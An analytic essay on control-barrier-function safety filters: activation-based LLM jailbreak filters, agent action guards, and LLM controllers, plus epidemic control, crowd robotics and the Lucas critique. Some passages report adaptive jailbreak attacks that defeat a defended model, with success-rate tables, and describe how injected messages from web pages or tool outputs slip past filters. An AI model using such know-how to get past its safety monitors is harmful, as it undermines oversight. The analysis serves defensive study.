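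They first collected internal states from safe and unsafe responses and trained small neural networks to tell them apart. Every token of an unsafe response counted as unsafe, even if only the end was harmful. When the classifier score b is negative during generation, the filter makes the smallest change that meets the usual barrier condition. In the main tests α was 0.01, so the condition requires the violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, and 37% of it may remain after 100 tokens. The filter performed much better in practice than this condition guarantees. The table shows the share of attacks that produced harmful text and the share of maths problems solved, without and with the filter.

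| Model | Known attack methods | Adaptive attack | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0% | 70% → 53% | 74.2% → 73.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 19.6% | 64.2% → 62.6% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% | 20.9% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 24.8% | 24.9% → 13.0% |

The known attacks applied nine methods from the training data to new harmful requests. The adaptive attack, which was not in the training data, searches for prompts that defeat the defended model. The filter was much less reliable against this attack, and Gemma's result had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between runs. Qwen lost nearly half its maths score, although Tran and colleagues say the method preserves the models' usefulness. Raising α to 1 reduced the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen to 2.7%, but the model then refused 77% of harmless test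 prompts, up from 28% originally.

The guarantee applies to the classifier's score, and Tran and colleagues say it depends on the classifier capturing the intended meaning of safety. A separate automated classifier labeled the test responses, so the success rates in the table are also based on a classifier's labels and don't measure harm to anyone.

Singh and colleagues prove a stronger result about a simpler system. They treat the depth of the network as time and move the first token to influence the last. Their safety condition uses a function that grows without bound as the toxicity score approaches a chosen margin below its limit, much like Kamaldar's energy function. The proof assumes that the classifier is smooth, time is continuous and actions can be any size.

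Singh and colleagues simulate two tokens moving on a circle and count a position as toxic if it is more than 60 degrees from a chosen direction. With the new filter, none of 150 trials crossed that limit, but 1.3% broke the margin, perhaps because the program worked in discrete steps. The median closest distance to the limit was 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary barrier filter, but the new filter used 56 times as much control effort. Under an adversarial disturbance of 0.1, 18% of trials with the new filter crossed the limit, compared with 55% with the ordinary one. They make no claim about deployed language models.

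Pandya and colleagues define failure by what happens after the model acts. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge of the road in a driving simulator, and the money left in the budget in a simulated shop. They trained a small language model called ReGuard to predict the smallest margin that would occur after a proposed action if the best available actions followed. When the prediction is negative, ReGuard replaces the action. The prediction plays the same role as h, although it is not strictly a control barrier function.

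In the driving test, ReGuard reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with access to the exact state succeeded in 85.2%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model without special training, succeeded in 39.5%. However, ReGuard detected only 56% of the actions from which it could not recover. In the shop, where it could remove only a few items before checkout, it kept seven of eight carts within a budget of $50, the same number as GPT-4o.

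ReGuard's safety function tracks real harm more closely than a toxicity score does, because it is learned from the harms themselves, such as collisions and overspent budgets. But the training required a simulator that reports these outcomes correctly, and ReGuard does not adapt if the real road or shop differs from the simulated one. Its failures also show that learning from the right outcomes is not enough to provide a barrier guarantee.

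### Known computations and unknown messages

An engineer who has a language model's weights can compute its next internal state exactly for any given token, so this part of the system has no residual to learn. The exact equations may still be too complicated for a convenient barrier condition. The unknown part comes from outside, in the next user message, web page or tool output.

A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms, so an engineer can't list them all as regimes. Messages with similar wording can also have different effects. For example, changing "test" to "live" in a database's name may make a command delete customers' records. Conformal prediction doesn't need a metric, but its ranking argument fails when attackers select new messages that defeat the filter, as they did in the adaptive attacks on Tran and colleagues' models.

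In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) propose that a language model should only set targets and limits for a fast conventional controller. They treat the model's mistakes as a disturbance that stays within a given bound with a stated probability, and assume that the controller's response to the model's settings is Lipschitz. They call the resulting stability argument a design template, not a theorem, and describe the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem.

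The assumption that the model's mistakes are bounded is easy to enforce when its output is a number. If a language model chooses the tank's target level and the controller accepts only targets between 0.2 and 0.8, no mistake in an accepted target can exceed 0.6. If the output is a command to delete files, there is no natural way to measure the size of a mistake.

### Bounds that engineers can enforce

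In software, engineers can often enforce a bound that they would have to estimate in many physical systems. For example, a rate limiter discards or delays excess requests, so the traffic behind it stays within the limit whatever users or attackers do, and a safety filter can rely on that limit without forecasting traffic.

Learning can weaken this protection. Bilal and colleagues allow a hybrid method that estimates arrivals from recent traffic and caps the estimate at the configured maximum. Suppose the rate limiter admits up to 30 packets per step but the estimate is 12. With 80 packets waiting and a queue limit of 100, the filter removes none. If 30 arrive, the queue reaches 110. The filter has to use the maximum of 30 instead of the estimate to keep the guarantee.

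Staged rollout similarly turns an abrupt update into a slow drift in the share of computers affected, at a rate the engineer chooses. If a faulty update reaches at most 1% of computers per hour and engineers stop it within two hours, it affects at most 2%. Under those limits, the CrowdStrike update would have crashed about 170,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike announced staged releases for such updates after the incident. The 2% bound fails if the first computers affected damage something that all the others share, such as a database, or if the fault stays hidden until a fixed date.

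Rollback provides a fallback action when a change goes wrong. *ARBITER* (2026) restricts each automatic server-cluster repair to one bounded change on one target and saves the previous state. The controller in *Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (2025) waits between changes and keeps a new configuration only if a test period confirms an improvement. In its main experiment, the 99th-percentile response time fell from 20.0 to 16.5 milliseconds.

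*Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) lets any control policy adjust the chips' clock speed within a fixed range. The guarantees come from the range, not from the policy. As a fallback, the controller moves its settings back towards the hardware default if responses become too slow.

Rollback works only if the system can still carry it out and the harm is reversible. The crashed Windows computers could not carry it out, and the harm from a data breach is not reversible. *Double Trouble* counts 260 million people whose data leaked in Japan over about half a year, which is more than twice the population because some people are counted more than once. Restoring an earlier configuration can close the leak but cannot recover the copied data, so a filter that protects such data has to block the action before it causes a leak.

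## Do social systems meet the assumptions?

An epidemic resembles the tank. New infections raise the number of people currently infected, recoveries lower it, and it has to stay below what hospitals can handle. A government can slow new infections with measures such as stay-at-home orders. Ames, Molnár and colleagues (2020) built a barrier filter on this basis in *Safety-Critical Control of Active Interventions for COVID-19 Mitigation*, which remains one of the strongest cases for using the method on a whole society.

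### Keeping infections below a limit

The simplest version uses the SIR model, which divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β₀(1 − u)SI/N − γI

where β₀ is the transmission rate without any measures and γ is the recovery rate. The action u is the level of intervention, from 0 for none to 1 for complete isolation. With h = I_max − I and α(h) = γh, the smallest intervention that meets the barrier condition is

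u = 1 − γN I_max/(β₀SI)

or zero if this is negative.

Ames, Molnár and colleagues fitted the model to US case counts from spring 2020 and estimated u from data on people's mobility. The counts lagged about 10 days behind infections, because people develop symptoms and get tested days after they are infected. *Safety-Critical Control of Compartmental Epidemiological Models with Measurement Delays* (Molnár, Singletary and colleagues, 2020) used data up to August and found a lag of 11 days. In mid-March, infections grew from a few thousand to more than 100,000 within 11 days, so a filter that relied on the published counts would have acted far too late. Both papers therefore run the model forward from the latest count to the present day and give the filter the predicted state.

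In a simulation that started on 1 June 2020, the filter of Molnár and colleagues kept infections below 200,000 while gradually reducing the intervention to zero. In a larger model that includes hospital patients and deaths, the filter limited the number of people in hospital to 40,000 and deaths to 400,000. Intervention affects these numbers only through infections, so their barriers are high-order. Ames, Molnár and colleagues applied the larger model to individual states and found that Michigan could relax its measures by more than half within 30 days, but Texas had to tighten its measures.

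With data up to 5 May, the larger model accurately predicted the next 25 days. A simulated reopening at a steady pace produced a peak like the one the US had that summer.

The SIR model forecast well, but the data did not determine its parameters. It fitted the spring data with any N from 7.5 million to 330 million, and measures are needed for a time roughly proportional to N. With the rates from the second paper and 90% of people still susceptible, the formula of Ames, Molnár and colleagues gives 55 days for the smallest N and more than six years for the largest. They used the smallest, and their SIR simulation predicted that all restrictions could end by mid-July. They attribute this prediction to the choice of N and recommend more detailed models.

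### A new variant or a drop in compliance

Neither paper's filter learns while it runs, and the simulations of Molnár and colleagues assumed that the fitted parameters and the delay were exactly right. Suppose instead that a variant makes transmission 50% faster when infections are at the limit of 200,000. The filter had set u so that new infections equalled recoveries, at 20% of current infections per day. New infections now run at 30%, so the total grows by 10% per day. The first counts from after the change arrive 11 days later, when infections have tripled to 600,000. To stay within the limit, the government would have had to keep infections below about 67,000 all along.

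That is the worst case, because a real variant starts with a few infections and usually takes weeks to displace the old one. β₀ therefore drifts instead of jumping, so a filter that keeps re-estimating β₀ has some time to adjust. Compliance can fall much faster, for example when a public holiday begins.

Molnár and colleagues prove a theorem about errors in u that also bounds the effect of lower compliance. Suppose the true intervention is always five percentage points below what the filter orders. With their rates, 90% of people susceptible and their choice of α(h) = 0.02h, the theorem guarantees only that infections stay below about 780,000, rather than the limit of 200,000. With α(h) = 0.2h, the bound is 216,000, because that filter tightens measures much more sharply once infections pass the limit.

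Case counts depend on the product β₀(1 − u), so we can't tell from them whether the virus has become more infectious or people have stopped complying. The difference matters because people who ignore the present rules may ignore stricter ones too. Mobility data helped at first but became less useful during the summer of 2020, when masks and distancing let people reduce transmission without staying at home.

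*Robust Safety-Critical Control of Networked SIR Dynamics* (Samadi, Butler and Paré, 2026) adds a margin for such errors and extends the method to several connected populations. One version of the margin is constant, and the other grows as infections fall because small case counts have large relative errors. In a simulation of three populations, both versions kept infections below the limits, but the growing margin required 47% more total intervention than the constant one.

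This is weak evidence for the guarantee. The theorem requires a known limit on the disturbance, which Samadi and colleagues set at 0.15, but their random noise had a standard deviation of 1. Unless they truncated the noise, its size would exceed 0.15 about 88% of the time. Two of the three populations also reached their maximum intervention, which suggests that the filter sometimes had no permitted action.

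A population's safety also depends on whether its neighbours cooperate. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (2024) gives an upper bound on how much non-compliance a member of a network can withstand from its neighbours, but computing the bound requires knowing the network's dynamics.

### Robots among people

For a robot in a crowd, other people's movements are part of the unknown dynamics. In *Safe Multi-Agent Interaction through Robust Control Barrier Functions with Learned Uncertainties*, Cheng, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020) predict each neighbour's next step with a Gaussian process. They tune the process beforehand on simulated encounters and update its predictions from each neighbour's recent motion. The filter guards against every movement within the 95% confidence region.

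The robot collided in 1.5% of 1,000 simulated trials with 3 to 12 other agents, compared with 15.0% for a filter without the learned margin. About half the agents ignored everyone else, and the rest avoided collisions to varying degrees. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the Gaussian assumption is strong. A person about to pass on either the left or the right has two likely paths, but a Gaussian centres on their average, which leads straight into the robot.

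*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with a neural network that is trained on recordings of real pedestrians and can represent both paths. A conformal method sets the margin from errors in the predicted barrier condition, and a second network adjusts the margin to the situation every 0.1 seconds. The table gives averages over 500 simulated runs in crowds.

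| Filter | Collisions | Safety violations | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% |

The adjusted margin prevented most collisions, but the rate of safety violations was still above one half. The guarantee covers only one step at a time. It also requires a further margin, which the printed algorithm omits, equal to the tolerated average excess error divided by the tolerated failure probability. If both are 0.01, this further margin is 1.

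*CoCoNav* (2026) reports that a robot with conformal margins reached its goal in every run even when conditions differed from those in the calibration data.

### People respond to the policy

Gonzales and colleagues trained their model on recordings of pedestrians who had no robot near them. If people walk differently around a robot, the recordings are a poor basis for predicting their behaviour, which may change again if the robot becomes more cautious or bolder.

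The economist Robert Lucas made the general form of this objection in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique*. Economists at the time described the economy with equations of the form

y_next = F(y, x, θ, shock)

where y is the state of the economy, x a policy variable such as a tax rate, and θ a list of fixed parameters. They estimated θ from past data, then simulated other policies with the same θ. Lucas objected that these equations summarise people's decisions, which depend on what people expect the government to do. If the government follows a rule with parameters λ, then θ is itself a function of λ, and a new rule changes the equations.

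Consumer spending is one of Lucas's examples. A household that expects a tax cut to last will spend most of it, but a household that knows the cut will end after a year will save much of it. An equation fitted to lasting cuts therefore overestimates how much a temporary one raises spending. Lucas accepted that such equations could forecast well in the short term, especially if economists kept re-estimating θ, but accurate forecasts under the old policy rule are no evidence about what happens under a new one.

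Whether a barrier-function filter can learn how people respond depends on what they respond to. If a pedestrian steps aside whenever a robot comes within two metres, the response depends only on the present state, and the filter can learn it like any other force. If people respond to what they expect the controller to do later, the present state and action no longer determine the residual. For example, if people know that restrictions begin at 200,000 infections, they may travel and meet friends just before that point. Transmission then rises as infections approach the limit, and data from before the rule was public don't show this effect.

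The 2024 survey *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* argues that the interaction is usually small when the controller keeps conservative safety margins, because a car that drives cautiously doesn't change how pedestrians behave. This is plausible for a single encounter, but over months pedestrians may learn that such cars always stop, and may start stepping out in front of them.

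### Retraining until the response settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the response to a model satisfies a Lipschitz condition. Deploying a model with parameters θ produces a distribution of data D(θ). If θ changes by one unit, the distribution moves by at most the sensitivity ε, measured as the average distance the data points have to move. Repeated retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced, deploying it and starting again.

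Whether this process settles also depends on the loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimises. Let γ be the least amount by which the slope of the loss rises when θ increases by one unit, so a high γ means a sharp minimum. Let β be the most that slope can change when a data point moves by one unit. The main theorem, stated in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), is that retraining converges to a unique stable point if ε is below γ/β. A stable point is a model that best fits the data it produces itself, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. Perdomo and colleagues show that the condition is tight.

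Suppose the tank's inflow comes from factories that discharge more when the controller is set to drain harder. If the controller estimates an inflow of θ, the true inflow is 0.2 + εθ. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the threshold is ε = 1. The controller starts with θ = 0 and sets θ to the latest inflow after every round. If the pump is strong enough, the level settles at 1 plus the amount by which the true inflow exceeds the estimate, as in the first tank example.

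| Round | Estimate (ε = 0.5) | Inflow | Level | Estimate (ε = 1.2) | Inflow | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.05 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 1.07 | 1.35 |

With ε = 1.2, the inflow grows without limit and by the fourth round exceeds what a pump with a maximum rate of 1 can drain. With ε = 0.5, the estimate converges to 0.4.

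Convergence does not guarantee safety. With ε = 0.5, the level is above 1 in every round and only approaches the limit from the unsafe side. The stable point can also be unsafe. If the inflow were 0.6 + 0.5θ, retraining would converge to 1.2, which is also more than that pump can drain.

To stay safe, the controller must allow for the response to a new model before using it. The update rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues includes such an allowance, with κ in the role of ε. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) takes a similar approach to planning among other agents. In the tank, the controller would choose a new estimate at least as large as the last inflow plus ε times the change in the estimate. After the first round, the smallest such estimate satisfies θ = 0.2 + 0.5θ, which gives θ = 0.4, and the level stays at or below 1 from then on. With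 ε = 1.2, no estimate is large enough.

The engineer needs to know ε in advance, which is at least as hard as knowing L for a machine. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes this requirement. It shows that a learner that retrains repeatedly and then picks one of the resulting models at random reaches stability without any assumption about how people respond. But this result is for the average over models, and a safety filter that happened to pick the tank's first estimate would let the level rise to 1.2.

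### How stable are economic relations?

Stock and Watson (1994), in *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations*, measured how often fitted relations between economic quantities change. They tested all 5,700 ways of using one of 76 monthly postwar US series to help forecast another. The tests indicated widespread instability. The version published in 1996 describes the instability as substantial in a significant fraction of the models. Economists have since found similar instability in many other macroeconomic and financial series.

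These results are evidence against assuming fixed parameters, but they don't prove Lucas right, because a relation can change for reasons unrelated to policy. They also don't show that the changes were abrupt, since a test for instability may respond to slow drift too.

The forecasting results are more discouraging for learning during operation. Stock and Watson compared 16 forecasting models, including some whose parameters adapt over time. The adaptive models had limited success in improving on simple models with fixed or regularly re-estimated parameters. Evidence that a relation has changed is therefore not enough to track its next change.

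### When a crowd is predictable

Defenders of these methods can reply that a controller rarely needs to predict one person far ahead, and physics limits how far anyone can move in a short time. A pedestrian who never moves faster than 2 m/s covers at most 0.2 metres in a step of 0.1 seconds, however they react to the robot. If the robot can stop or move away quickly, this limit may be enough for safety without any model of human behaviour.

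An epidemic filter can't use a horizon shorter than the reporting delay of 10 or 11 days, which gives people time to read about a new rule and change their plans. It has to rely instead on large numbers of people, whose independent decisions even out just as requests to a busy server do. If each of a million people has a 30% probability of going out on a given evening, the total is about 300,000 with a standard deviation of 458, or 0.15% of the total.

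But if each pair of people's decisions has a correlation of just 0.01, the standard deviation is about 45,800, a hundred times larger. The relative variation then stays near 15% no matter how many people are added.

When people imitate each other, a small change in individuals can cause a large change in how many people act. In a 1978 example by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, 100 people are deciding whether to join a riot. One joins unprompted, one joins if at least one other person has, one if at least two have, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needed one other now needs two, only the first person riots. No useful Lipschitz bound describes this crowd, and a survey of average attitudes would hardly detect the change.

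Coordination has a similar effect when each person's best choice depends on what others do. A depositor who expects other customers to withdraw their money has good reason to withdraw first, so a sound bank can lose its deposits within days. A shared source of information can also synchronise people who never observe each other. If a navigation app directs 40% of the drivers on a motorway to the same side road, they all reach it within minutes.

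When a government announces new restrictions based on its epidemic controller, millions of people hear the news on the same day, so their decisions are least independent when the filter intervenes.
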